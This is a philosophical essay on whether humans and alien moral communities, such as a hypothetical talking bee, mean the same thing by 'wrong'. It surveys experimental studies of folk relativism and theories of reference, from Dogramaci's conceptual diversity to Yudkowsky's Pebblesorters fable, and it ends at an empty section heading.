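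For some children the other puppet was Tom, who was also local. For the rest it was Bontakon, a worm-like puppet from the planet Noxo, where people eat grass, hate ice cream, never sleep and do not live in houses. The experimenter asked each child which puppet was right, and then whether only one or both could be right.

Children of all ages mostly answered that only one could be right. In the moral cases, the nine-year-olds said "both" more often about Max and the alien Bontakon than about Max and Tom, while the younger children showed no clear difference. The nine-year-olds made no such distinction when the puppets disagreed about whether somebody could turn a stone into a real elephant. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children begin to temper their objectivism by early school age, but their evidence for a change with age is weak, because a direct test of whether the alien made more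 difference to the older children than to the younger ones was not significant.

The nine-year-olds had their own opinions, since they sided with Max in about 93 percent of the moral cases. They were less confident when they answered "both" (a mean of 2.6 on a four-point scale) than when they answered "only one" (3.6). The description of Noxo said that he eats grass and never sleeps but did not mention right and wrong, so some of the children apparently inferred for themselves that such a creature might have different rules about pulling hair.

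### What "both could be right" leaves open

A student who thinks that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right may be a relativist, who believes that stabbing the passer-by is wrong relative to human standards and permissible relative to the Pentar's. Sarkissian and colleagues favour this reading.

But the student may think that the Pentar has a different concept, as Dogramaci's view of conceptual diversity would allow. The Pentar would then be saying something true that has nothing to do with permissibility. The wording of the questionnaire makes this reading less natural, since the Pentar is described in plain English as thinking the act "morally permissible". The reading is still possible, because a translator with no exact equivalent for a foreign word often has to use the nearest one.

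The student might also doubt that the Pentar is making a moral judgement at all. A creature that cares mainly about pentagons may call a stabbing permissible only because it leaves the number of pentagons unchanged. In that case the Pentar has no moral opinion, so it hasn't made a moral mistake. This doubt is much less natural about the Mamilons, who are humans with a traditional culture, yet mean agreement had already fallen by a full point when students considered them.

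A more damaging possibility is that students think the distant judge has misunderstood what happened. A student may doubt that anyone would approve of stabbing a stranger to test a knife, and so assume that the Mamilon has a duel or a ritual in mind. The classmate and the Mamilon would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if morality is objective. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), report that Sousa and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, and they find it convincing. It would explain why ratings fall as the judge becomes more foreign, even if no student is a relativist. Researchers could test it by telling students that the Mamilon knows exactly what Dylan did and why. They could also ask directly whether the Mamilon's word means "wrong".

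### Beebe's comparison with "I"

Beebe thinks the meaning of moral words best explains these answers. If he says "I am an epistemologist" and you say "I am not an epistemologist", you don't contradict each other, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Beebe argues that what "wrong" contributes to a sentence also varies, depending on the moral standards in force where the speaker uses it. He calls this view indexical moral relativism. Two classmates who disagree about Dylan normally share the same standards, so they contradict each other. A classmate and a Pentar have different standards, so both may be right. If people in a conversation share too few standards, their moral claims may be neither true nor false.

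Beebe also uses the answers to argue against several rival theories. If "wrong" had the same content whoever used it, people should say that somebody must be mistaken whether Jim is arguing with a student or with an alien. If "Stabbing is wrong" just meant "I disapprove of stabbing", two classmates who disagreed about Dylan could both be right, which most people deny.

In John MacFarlane's subtler form of relativism, a claim keeps the same content everywhere, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Beebe replies that students who assess the Pentar's opinion by their own standards should find it false, since they all come from a culture that condemns stabbing strangers. They should therefore agree that somebody must be wrong, but many did not.

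Beebe has other evidence that people's answers depend on how settled a question seems. He and his collaborators surveyed teenagers and adults in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. People more often said one side of a disagreement must be mistaken when they held strong opinions on the issue and believed their society agreed about it. On his account, disagreement within a society makes it less clear which standards are in force, and so less clear that two speakers are contradicting each other.

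His argument depends on treating what people say about Jim and the Pentar as evidence of what "wrong" means. Khoo and Knobe defend this assumption with an example. One person says that the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second, and someone elsewhere says that it is not 186,000 miles per second "here". People who know no physics may think that both could be correct. They would be mistaken about light, but their answer would still show that "here" can refer to different places. Similarly, people who think that Jim and the Pentar could both be right might be mistaken about morality, but their answer would still show that the meaning of "wrong" allows this.

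The comparison works if people draw on their knowledge of English. But they may instead be applying a theory of morality they picked up at school or from friends, and Khoo and Knobe concede that such beliefs might override what people implicitly know about the language. Dowell's doubt that ordinary speakers can tell what a stranger's word means applies here too.

Beebe considers it a virtue of his theory that it does not imply widespread mistakes by ordinary speakers about their own language. Yet people who answered the same question about the same Pentar gave very different answers. Beebe can explain this by saying they had different ideas about which standards were in force. Someone who believes that "wrong" always has the same content can instead say they had different ideas about what the Pentar was thinking. The ratings do not favour either explanation.

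### Do the questions measure beliefs about morality?

Many researchers, including Beebe in his earlier work, took the answer that only one person can be right as a sign of belief in objective moral truth. Beebe now shows that it isn't one. A cultural relativist would say that only one of two girls from the same town can be right about hitting, because the town's norms settle the matter. Two Americans who disagree about which side of the road to drive on can't both be right either, though nobody thinks that driving on the right is an objective truth. The question measures whether people think two claims can both be true. The Moral Twin Earth argument depends on that judgment, so the criticism matters less here than it does for conclusions about who believes in objective morality.

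Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, collect ten further worries about such studies. For example, participants may be answering a different question from the one intended, such as whether the act is wrong or how much people agree about it, and many studies do not offer them the position they hold. Pölzler and Wright also complain that some of the stories, including those of Sarkissian and colleagues, are unrealistic or humorous.

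In their own survey, Pölzler and Wright first explained the difference between a moral judgement and a claim about the nature of morality, and checked that participants understood it. In one task, participants chose whether moral facts are best described as discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth of a moral sentence depends both on their own moral beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture.

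That result is hard to reconcile with what the Baruch students said about Sam. If moral truth depended partly on each person's own beliefs, Sam and the classmate should often both be right about Dylan, but most students seem to have thought that they could not both be right. People may well answer differently when choosing a theory of morality than when judging two particular speakers. If so, a survey that measures their theories better may not measure the intuition that Horgan and Timmons rely on any better.

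Moss and colleagues suggest that people give relativist answers partly to show tolerance. In their experiments, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, but less morally serious. Participants also changed their answers when asked to reply in whatever way would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when merely told that such a person would evaluate them. People evidently can use these answers to show tolerance, but it is unclear how often they do so without prompting. A wish to seem tolerant might explain relativist answers about an Amazonian tribe, but it is less obvious that it would explain relativist answers about Pentars.

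### What this means for Moral Twin Earth

The intuition behind Moral Twin Earth is that the Earthling and the twin disagree and that they cannot both be right. Horgan and Timmons treat these two beliefs as going together, but participants in Khoo and Knobe's experiments did not. They were confident that Jim and the alien disagreed, but were divided over whether either had to be incorrect. This weakens the inference from disagreement to shared meaning, at least for speakers very unlike us. A defender of Boyd's causal theory could accept that Earthlings and twins disagree without granting that their claims conflict.

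The twins are not much like the Pentars, however. Horgan and Timmons are persuaded that the twins have moral words by the role of guilt and choice, which Sarkissian and colleagues did not mention when they described the Mamilons and the Pentars. Someone who is unsure whether a Pentar can be wrong about Dylan might therefore be quite sure about a twin. But the twins come from a different planet and a different moral tradition, and people were already less certain about the Mamilons than about Sam. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the near-unanimity that Horgan and Timmons assume.

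The bee is harder to classify because she is stranger than any Mamilon but, unlike the Pentars, has affections, blames her sisters and suffers remorse. If people responded to her as they did to the Mamilons and the Pentars, most would think the human was entitled to tell her "No, killing a brother is wrong", but many would hesitate to call anything she had said false.

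## If moral words mean what their users mostly apply them to

A translator who reaches the hive without a dictionary has to assume something about what the bees believe, and it makes sense to assume that they are mostly right about their surroundings. Suppose they make a certain sound when it rains. She will translate it as "It is raining" rather than "It is sunny", because that makes nearly everything they say with it true instead of false. N. L. Wilson named this rule the *principle of charity* in 1959. On his version, a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later made the principle famous.

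According to the view Dogramaci calls *Truth-Max*, truth also helps determine what beliefs are about. Within certain constraints, a creature's beliefs have whichever contents make as many of them true as possible. The bees' sound would therefore mean rain even if no one ever translated it.

Philosophers disagree about the constraints. Quine expected people to be mostly right about what they can observe around them. Boyd's causal account implies something similar about the things that causally regulate how people use their words. Timothy Williamson proposes maximizing knowledge instead of true belief. All three proposals allow a great deal of error. Dogramaci gives the example of a person who is kidnapped overnight and turned into a brain in a vat. At first, most of her beliefs about her surroundings are false, but her memories are still true, and in time she will form true beliefs about her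 new surroundings.

Dogramaci's main reason for accepting Truth-Max is that people attribute beliefs to each other partly to learn from what others say, which works only if the beliefs they attribute tend to be true. He admits that this reason is harder to apply to morality, because many philosophers doubt that people should take moral claims on trust. But it fits the bee rather well. If her moral word is about damage to the hive, she is a good source of information about what damages the hive, whereas if it means "wrong", the human has to regard her as a very poor source on what is wrong.

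### Counting the bee's remarks

Suppose the translator records 100 typical remarks in which the bee either condemns an act, using the word so far translated as "wrong", or declines to condemn one. The translator considers whether the word refers to wrongness, as the human uses the term, or to damage to the hive. The numbers are invented.

| What the bee does | Remarks | True if the word refers to wrongness | True if it refers to damage to the hive |
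|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns hoarding food or deserting the hive | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Condemns sparing a surplus brother | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Denies that killing a surplus brother is "wrong" | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Condemns tormenting a trapped wasp, which she thinks brings bad weather | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Condemns what a sister did last night, thinking she stole honey, when she was asleep and a mouse took it | 6 | 0 | 0 |
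| Total | 100 | 44 | 90 |

Truth-Max favours damage to the hive by 90 to 44. The bee's word need not be a synonym for "damages the hive", since she also uses it to blame her sisters and feels guilty when it applies to her. The two expressions might pick out the same acts, just as "water" and "H2O" pick out the same liquid.

On Truth-Max, the human's "wrong" gets its reference in the same way as the bee's word, so the count doesn't assume that the human is right about brothers. If the translator recorded 100 of the human's remarks, she would find him condemning the killing of brothers and praising mercy, and many of those remarks would be false if "wrong" referred to damage to the hive. To tell what the bee means, she only has to know what each species mostly condemns, whereas on Sayre-McCord's view she would first have to know whether the killing is wrong.

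A third candidate does better than either of these. On this interpretation, the bee's word refers to being on a list of exactly the acts she condemns, so all 100 of her remarks are true, including those about the sister who was asleep. If words were interpreted this way, nobody could ever apply one wrongly, so the constraints have to exclude it. Dogramaci leaves the task of excluding it to other parts of the theory of content determination, because he thinks his case against relativism doesn't depend on it.

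### Conceptual diversity

Dogramaci combines Truth-Max with moral realism in a view he calls *conceptual diversity*. He states it for claims about reasons, but it extends easily to wrongness. The view has four clauses.

1. Any moral community that coherently uses a term of moral praise and blame expresses a moral concept with it, and the content of this concept is a relation.
2. The community's moral code is not one of the things that the relation connects.
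3. The relation therefore has only as many places as it appears to have. "This is a reason for her to do that" is about a consideration, a person and an act, with no fourth item in the background.
4. The relation really does hold of the things to which the community typically applies the term.

According to the first clause, the bee has a moral concept. Dogramaci doesn't say exactly what makes a concept moral, but he suspects that moral language helps social animals coordinate, and that many different concepts could do this. The second and third clauses imply that when the bee condemns a sister for sparing a brother, she is talking about what the sister did, not about the morality of bees. The fourth implies that she is usually right.

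For the fourth clause to hold, there must be a suitable property or relation for every community's moral word. Dogramaci thinks there always is, because for any set of possible acts, some property belongs to those acts and to no others. The acts that a utilitarian would call right share such a property, and so do the acts that a Kantian would call right. He accepts that people could have had moral concepts, different from ours, that they correctly used to praise infanticide or screaming at purple things.

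He compares moral concepts with food concepts. The Aztecs said many true things about avocados and nothing about olives, while the ancient Egyptians talked about olives and not avocados. Each people's history explains why it had its concepts, but nobody would infer from this that its beliefs about food were unreliable, or true only relative to a cuisine.

He also compares morality to colour, a comparison he takes from Mark van Roojen. On David Hilbert's theory, colours are properties that objects have whether or not anyone sees them, but evolution determines which of the many possible colour concepts a species uses. Real honeybees can see ultraviolet but not red. A talking bee might have a word for a petal pattern that no human has ever noticed, and what she said about it could be true without making anything humans say about red false.

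The comparisons show that different species can have different concepts and all be right. A human who learned the bee's colour words could add them to his own, just as Aztecs who learned about olives didn't have to give up avocados. But he couldn't do the same with the bee's moral word, because each species uses its moral word to decide what to do, and a brother can't be both killed and spared.

On any such view, the two communities do not contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons consider this an objection to the view, but Dogramaci considers it an advantage, because a community then need not worry that its rivals are right and it is wrong.

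### The relativism of Harman and Street

Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street also want to avoid saying that most communities are wrong about morality, but they do it by adding a moral framework to the content of claims about reasons. They think people have discovered, or ought to accept, that this framework is part of what makes claims about reasons true, though it isn't part of the meaning of the word "reason".

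Harman models his view on Einstein's theory of relativity. Whether two events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, though people used to think it did not. Harman thinks it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that everything they had said about simultaneity was false, and kinder to say that their judgements were true relative to a frame they didn't know about.

Harman treats moral judgements in the same way. Some moral conflicts rest on such basic differences in outlook that no reasoning will resolve them. Someone who believes in absolute moral truth might explain this by saying that some people are badly placed to discover that truth. Harman prefers to say that an act can be right relative to one moral framework and wrong relative to another.

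Street begins with the fact that people can't avoid asking what they have reason to do, so they can't regard all their own answers as unreliable. But she argues that if the true answers did not depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led people to them. She concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own attitudes.

Dogramaci thinks that Harman and Street both rely on the principle of charity, though neither mentions it here. On his reading, they look for an interpretation that makes most of people's moral judgements true, and they choose relativism because they think it is the only one available. He replies that conceptual diversity makes just as many of those judgements true without adding a framework to their content.

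Paul Boghossian objects that Harman is charitable to people's judgements about mass and simultaneity but not to their judgements about what they were saying. Dogramaci sets this objection aside, but it seems to support his view, on which people who think they are making absolute claims are doing so. However, Dogramaci's view is uncharitable in another way. Hare's missionary surely believed he was contradicting the islanders, but conceptual diversity implies that he probably wasn't.

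Harman and Street prefer to judge a claim about someone's reasons by that person's code, not the speaker's. Suppose the human tells the bee that she has a reason to spare her brother, and she denies it. Both claims are about what the bee's attitudes support, so they contradict each other, and the bee is right if her attitudes really do support the killing. A relativist who judged each claim by the speaker's code would instead say that both are right. If they discussed whether the human should kill his own brother, Harman and Street's view would make the human right.

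Harman tentatively suggests that relativists could also talk in a way that expresses their own approval or disapproval. The human could then keep condemning the killing, but he would have to admit that the bee has no reason to stop.

### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street accepts that the same is true of some humans. She imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who enjoys torturing people and whose attitudes all fit together. He isn't overlooking any fact, and nothing else he cares about counts against the torture. Street says he has no reason to stop. Harman says similar things about Hitler.

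Dogramaci finds this absurd and thinks it results from putting the framework inside the claim. If a claim has a place for something, people can change what goes there. For example, a teacher who says "If you are a student, you should listen to me" means a student of hers. If she says "If you are a student of anarchism, you should listen to me", she has said something different and probably false. In the same way, relativists can put Caligula's attitudes in the place for a framework, and they then have to say that he has no reason to stop.

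On conceptual diversity, there is no such place to fill. The moral code of the speaker's community helps to determine what "reason" means, but the resulting claim is about Caligula and his victims. Similarly, "Snow is white" is true partly because of what the words mean in English, but it is not about English. So anyone who uses our concept can truly say that Caligula has a reason to stop, whatever he wants. Even if everyone came to approve of torture, he would still have a reason to stop in our present sense of "reason", though people might by then use the word in a different sense.

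The real Caligula presumably shared a moral concept with other Romans, so he couldn't have made torture permissible by approving of it. But a planet of coherent Caligulas could have its own moral word. If conceptual diversity is right, they would say something true when they used that word to approve of torture.

Street has objected to Boyd that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes could show that one community's sense of "good" is better than the other's. *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) reports Timothy Williamson's reply that even if the communities are not disagreeing, both might be expressing truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. On this view, only the choice of what to talk about depends on their attitudes. Clarke-Doane agrees but points out that the communities may still conflict over what to do. He thinks that, for practical purposes,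 they might as well be disagreeing about what they ought to do.

The human and the bee are also in this position if conceptual diversity is true. He can truly say that killing a brother is wrong, even when a bee does it, and that she has a reason to stop. She can truly say that the killing is not "wrong" in her sense, and that he would be failing in his "duty" if he interfered. Unlike relativism, conceptual diversity doesn't require him to take back what he said about her reasons. But she has no more reason, in her own sense of the word, to listen to him than she would if relativism were true.

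Harman came to think that moral relativism is best treated as a version of Boyd's kind of realism. He had a point, because conceptual diversity and relativism can agree about what each community condemns and why. But they differ over what people are entitled to say about outsiders, so anyone who is sure that Caligula has a reason to stop should prefer conceptual diversity.

### Where a moral community ends

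Conceptual diversity assigns moral concepts to communities rather than to individuals. Dogramaci's reason is that people usually defer to their community about what a word means. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people can tell the difference. He also finds it obvious that members of one community can contradict each other about morality. For example, a racist congressman does not have a private moral concept that makes his opinions true.

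Dogramaci thinks the actual world has contained many moral communities with different concepts, but he admits that it is hard to say where one community stops and another starts. A person can belong to a country, a church and a profession, which may condemn different things. If vegans count as a separate community, then they and meat-eaters no longer contradict each other about pork. But treating all humans as one community would mean that Aztecs and Egyptians contradict each other about human sacrifice, and Dogramaci denies that they do.

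The human and the bee seem an easier case, since they begin with no common history. But suppose 900 bees and 100 humans settle in the same valley, learn each other's languages and end up with a single moral word. If they have become one community, bees now make most of the remarks about surplus brothers, and the word will probably refer to something that makes those remarks true. A human who still says that it is wrong to kill a brother will then be saying something false, although the same statement used to be true and his feelings have not changed.

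Dogramaci could reply that humans and bees remain separate communities until they defer to each other about the use of moral words. But people often refuse to defer to their moral opponents in the same town. If refusing were enough to put them in separate communities, the racist congressman could have his private concept after all, by refusing to defer to others.

### Whole communities and lone reformers

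Conceptual diversity allows a community to make some moral mistakes. The bee who condemned her sleeping sister was wrong because she had the facts wrong. If the bees had miscounted their stores and could easily have fed the brothers they killed, they would also be wrong about those killings. But under the fourth clause, a community can't be wrong about most of the things it typically applies its moral words to.

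Most people think that whole societies were wrong about slavery. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 moral remarks, members of a slave-owning society condemn cruelty to free people, and in the other ten they deny that cruelty to slaves is wrong. If "wrong" refers to all cruelty, 90 of the remarks are true. If it refers only to cruelty to free people, all 100 are true. Truth-Max therefore favours the second interpretation, on which the slave owners made no mistake. The same result follows for any prejudice that people apply consistently, because there are so many properties that one of them will fit it.

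Dogramaci thinks of a community's usage as extending over a long time, which helps a little. If the same society later abolished slavery and condemned it for centuries, those later remarks would also count, and the slave owners might turn out to have been wrong. But then whether they were wrong depends partly on who won, since they would have been right if the abolitionists had lost and the society had kept its slaves.

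A reformer who opposes nearly everyone is in an even worse position. A bee might agree that there isn't enough food for the brothers but say that it is still "wrong" to kill them. If she means the same thing by the word as her sisters do, what she says is false. She may persuade them, and in time the hive may use the word as she does, but this would give the word a new meaning and would not show that she had been right. She could instead start her own community with a different moral concept, but then she would no longer be contradicting the sisters she wants to persuade.

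If members of a community share its moral concept, the racist congressman is wrong when most people around him reject racism, but his opponents are wrong in a society where nearly everyone accepts it. This seems to me a serious problem, especially where people most want to say that the majority was mistaken.

### Properties that are easier to refer to

The trouble comes from scoring interpretations only by how many remarks they make true. David Lewis suggested a second factor, responding to Putnam's argument that far too many interpretations make a person's beliefs true. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning they mark real divisions in the world. The most natural ones might be the basic properties of physics. According to the theory of *reference magnetism*, which philosophers often attribute to Lewis, words tend to refer to natural properties even when a less natural property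 fits their use equally well or slightly better.

In the usual example, something is *grue* if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed afterwards. Before that date, every emerald people have called "green" is also grue, so their use of the word for emeralds fits both properties. Reference magnetism implies that they mean green, because green is the more natural property.

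Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied this idea to moral words in 2016. Moral permissibility is probably a long way from the basic properties of physics, so Lewis's ranking by closeness to physics would not favour it. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains that Dunaway and McPherson therefore count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural. They think moral theory qualifies as such a science, which makes permissibility perfectly natural too. On this view, if Kant was right about morality, even a planet of utilitarians would use "permissible" to refer to what Kant described. Many of the utilitarians' moral beliefs would be false, but the property's naturalness would outweigh this in determining what the word refers to.

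We can see how this affects the bee by giving each candidate up to 80 points for naturalness and adding them to the number of true remarks. These points are invented too.

| What the bee's word refers to | True remarks | Points for naturalness | Total | Total if naturalness counts half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 44 | 80 | 124 | 84 |
| Damage to the hive | 90 | 30 | 120 | 105 |
| Being on the list of acts she condemns | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

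Wrongness now scores 124 and damage to the hive 120, so the human and the bee contradict each other about killing brothers, and the bee is mistaken about that and much else. But if naturalness counts for only half as much, damage to the hive scores higher and the contradiction disappears. Lewis's idea does not specify how many true remarks a given amount of naturalness is worth, so Dunaway and McPherson need it to be worth a lot.

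The points also assume that the human's word, not the bee's, picks out the basic property of moral theory. A bee philosopher would presumably give the 80 points to the property that bees condemn, and conclude that humans had been talking about that property too but misapplying their word for it. Reference magnetism can make the two species talk about the same thing, but a translator who doesn't know which property is more natural can't tell which species is right.

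### A community of egoists

Laura and François Schroeter noticed a difficulty for this approach in 2013. If following convention, satisfying preferences, promoting human flourishing and obeying Kant's principle are all natural, then naturalness won't help us choose between them. Dunaway and McPherson can answer that some of these are not basic properties of any serious science. Williams thinks that a version of the difficulty defeats their view anyway.

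He imagines a community of egoists who have a concept that plays the same role as our concept of wrongness, for example in leading them to blame people. But they apply it to any act that doesn't serve the agent's own interests as well as possible. Self-interest might well be a basic property in economics, psychology or the theory of prudence. If so, it is just as natural as moral wrongness, and far more of the egoists' remarks are true if their word refers to it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 are true if the word refers to failing to maximize self-interest, and 40 if it refers to wrongness. If each property also gets 80 points for naturalness, the totals are 170 and 120. The egoists' word therefore doesn't refer to wrongness, and giving naturalness more weight wouldn't change this because it would raise both totals equally.

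This matters because Dunaway and McPherson wanted to explain *referential stability*, the thesis that any concept with the practical role of wrongness refers to wrongness, whatever its users apply it to. Williams argues that no adjustment to the theory will fix the problem, because as long as some other property of acts is as natural as wrongness, one can imagine a community that mistakes that property for wrongness.

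The bee may already be an example. Biologists explain a lot about social insects by what helps or harms the colony's reproduction. If damage to the colony is a basic property in biology, it should get 80 points in the table instead of 30. Its total is then 170, against 124 for wrongness, so the human and the bee are again talking about different things.

Van Roojen suggests that how natural a property is depends on the subject people are thinking about. A property that is natural for biology might not be natural for ethics, so the bee's word could still refer to wrongness if she was thinking about ethics. But to apply this, the translator would have to know whether the bee was thinking about ethics or about managing a hive, which is close to what the translator was trying to find out. The Schroeters make a similar objection, which Williams endorses, that the subject people are thinking about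 seems to depend on the content of their thoughts, so it can't help explain where that content comes from.

Someone who rejects referential stability, as Dogramaci does, can accept what Williams says about the egoists and conclude that they have a different moral concept. Such a person may still use reference magnetism. Cruelty is a more natural property than cruelty to free people, and the slave owners' word refers to it if it has an advantage of just over ten points. The slave owners would then be wrong about their slaves, and a lone abolitionist would be right. The bee's word refers to wrongness rather than damage to the hive only if wrongness has an advantage of more than 46 points. So if naturalness counts for something but not too much, a society can be wrong about slavery even though the bees are right, in their own sense, about killing their brothers. This doesn't make the bee who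 opposes those killings right, because half of her community's remarks are against her.

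## If moral words mean what their users would accept on reflection

A bee who objects to killing surplus brothers probably thinks her sisters would agree with her if they heard her out. If a moral word refers to whatever its users mostly apply it to, the sisters are still right, in their sense of the word, until enough of them start using it differently. But several philosophers think a moral word refers to what its users would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts and had heard every argument. On that view, the lone bee is right if her sisters would agree with her under those conditions, even if they never do.

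If calling an act wrong means that one would disapprove of it after hearing every argument, people could easily be mistaken about what is wrong. And if two people who disagree now would end up with the same view, at least one of them is wrong now. This makes the idea more appealing than the cruder one that someone who calls an act wrong is merely reporting her own disapproval. On the cruder view, as *Moral Disagreement*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out, a person who calls eating meat wrong and one who calls it permitted could both be right. They could also hardly be wrong, since people usually know what they disapprove of.

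### The Pebblesorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, illustrated his version of this view with a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, but they can't explain what makes a size correct. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers built many more of that size. Over the next few centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to suspect that 91 was incorrect, and eventually they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original.

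Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and even the country that had been building heaps of 1,957 agreed to stop. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why this was persuasive, but 19 times 103 is 1,957, and 7 times 13 is 91. The heaps that Pebblesorters still approve of after an argument like this all contain a prime number of pebbles.

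Suppose that in Biko's time the Pebblesorters called 100 heaps "correct", of which 80 were prime and 20 were heaps of 91. If we choose the meaning that makes the most of their remarks true, "correct" meant something like "prime or 91", and Biko's followers made no mistake. If the word refers to what they would accept on reflection, it meant "prime", because they would have changed their minds when someone arranged the 91 pebbles in seven rows of 13. On this second interpretation, anyone who called a heap of 91 incorrect while Biko was alive was right, however few people agreed.

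The theory also helps explain how slave owners could be wrong about slavery, which is Yudkowsky's main example of moral progress. Slave owners who denied that cruelty to slaves was wrong were mistaken if they would have given up that opinion after hearing every argument. They would have been mistaken even if the abolitionists had lost. But if some slave owners would have remained unmoved, their denial may have been true in their own sense of "wrong", because the theory counts people as mistaken only where reflection would correct them.

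Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps just drift over time and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They point out that people still disagree about large heaps. On Yudkowsky's view, this shows only that the Pebblesorters haven't yet found the answers. (They also debate whether an artificial intelligence would agree with them about which heaps are correct, and most of them assume that a sufficiently intelligent one would.)

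A human who knows about primes can tell the Pebblesorters which heaps are correct, but he doesn't want to build any. Yudkowsky concludes that their word "correct" and our word "right" refer to different things. A Pebblesorter who says 103 is correct isn't contradicting a human who says it would be right to leave the pebbles alone and save a drowning child. This doesn't settle whether heap-sorting could count as a morality.

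### A standard that nobody can write down

Yudkowsky sets out the theory behind the fable in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), starting with a child tied to a railway track. If you should save the child, you should flip the switch that stops the train, so you should pull the string that flips the switch and press the button that pulls the string. A simple machine for saving children could plan like this by labelling actions that lead to the child's survival. It is a fact that pressing the button saves the child, even though the label isn't a physical part of the button. Similarly, 17 objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided into groups of five, even though no single object has a remainder attached to it.

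Yudkowsky thinks the human "should" is a label of this kind, but much more complicated. It depends on whether everyone survived, how happy they are, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. It also depends on arguments that would change the speaker's mind if she heard them. Nobody could write down or inspect the whole standard, so people can be wrong about what it implies, just as they can get a long sum wrong.

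The standard stays the same even if the speaker's values change. Suppose somebody slips a man a pill that makes him want to kill people. Yudkowsky says that killing would still be wrong, because "wrong" refers to the standard that the man's values picked out before he took the pill. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, takes Yudkowsky to mean that "right" is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation, as Putnam thought "water" does. Our values help determine what "right" refers to, but saving a child is right because the child lives, not because anyone wants her to. As with conceptual diversity, the speaker's outlook is not part of what she says. But someone who had always had a killer's values would speak a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right" would be true.

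### When two humans disagree

In 2008, Chappell objected that this theory leaves people nothing to disagree about. If Bob says abortion is wrong, his statement is true as long as his morality prohibits abortion, and presumably it does. Yudkowsky replied that Bob's morality is not a list of his opinions. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he may never have heard an argument that would persuade him. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a bad influence without noticing that it still affects his view of abortion.

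Yudkowsky then imagines how Bob and another speaker would describe their dispute if they were unusually sophisticated. She asks whether Bob thinks most humans ought to be open to persuasion that abortion is wrong, and he says yes. She thinks abortion is right, and that most humans would agree if they knew what she knows and had heard the same arguments. Since both believe they are applying a shared standard, they conclude that they disagree.

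She points out that they may be wrong about this, because neither of them can inspect their own standard. Bob answers that the standards needn't be identical. If they are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, then either he or she is mistaken about abortion. If the standards would never give the same answer, he and she are both wrong to think they mean the same thing by "right".

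On this theory, people can argue for years without knowing whether they disagree. Putnam and Nozick never agreed about government welfare, and whether they contradicted each other depends on what they would have said if, in Yudkowsky's phrase, they had "a million years to think about it". Yudkowsky recommends giving other humans the benefit of the doubt, since humans have similar minds. Even a psychopath shares our standard if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about people. But in Yudkowsky's view, an agent that only wants paperclips and one that only wants pencils do not disagree, because they are just doing different things.

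### Lewis, Smith and Jackson

David Lewis proposed a related theory in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He said that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means when we imagine it as fully as possible. To value something is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug does not value it. "We" are the speaker and others like the speaker. If bees would value different things from humans under ideal conditions, then different things are valuable for them. Lewis thought it would be little comfort if all actual humans had the same dispositions, since they might easily have had others.

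In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, meaning that you had no false beliefs, knew everything relevant, and had desires that fit together into a justified whole. He thinks our concept of a reason requires all fully rational agents to want the same thing for the same circumstances. If a fully rational human and a fully rational bee would still want different things done in an overcrowded hive, then there are no moral facts about what should be done there. The human would be mistaken in saying that killing a brother is wrong, and the bee would be mistaken in saying that it is a duty, though right that it isn't wrong. Smith is hopeful that fully rational agents would agree, partly because moral arguments have often produced agreement in the past.

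Frank Jackson begins with folk morality, the moral opinions, practices and intuitions that people share. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, explain how this can give moral words a reference. Folk morality gives "wrong" a role, part of which is that people who do wrong things usually deserve blame and usually had strong reasons not to do them. The word refers to the property that best fits this role, if it fits well enough. Some of folk morality can therefore be false, just as everyday physics wrongly treats weight and mass as the same thing. Jackson's theory uses *mature* folk morality, the tidier version that people would reach after enough debate.

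Jackson expected that people would converge on one mature morality. If they didn't, he was prepared to talk about what is right for a particular moral community, meaning a group of people who would converge. This is a better way of separating communities than asking who defers to whom. A racist congressman belongs to the same community as his opponents if he would eventually agree with them, however stubbornly he refuses to listen now. If 900 bees and 100 humans settled in one valley, the bees' numbers wouldn't by themselves change what the humans meant by their moral words.

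Horgan and Timmons stipulated that their humans and Martians would reach different moral theories even after ideal reflection. The two species would not contradict each other on Yudkowsky's and Jackson's accounts, but they would on Smith's, because both would be making claims about what any rational agent would want. Smith would still have to say that neither species had discovered a moral truth that the other had missed.

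### Sonya, Kano and charity

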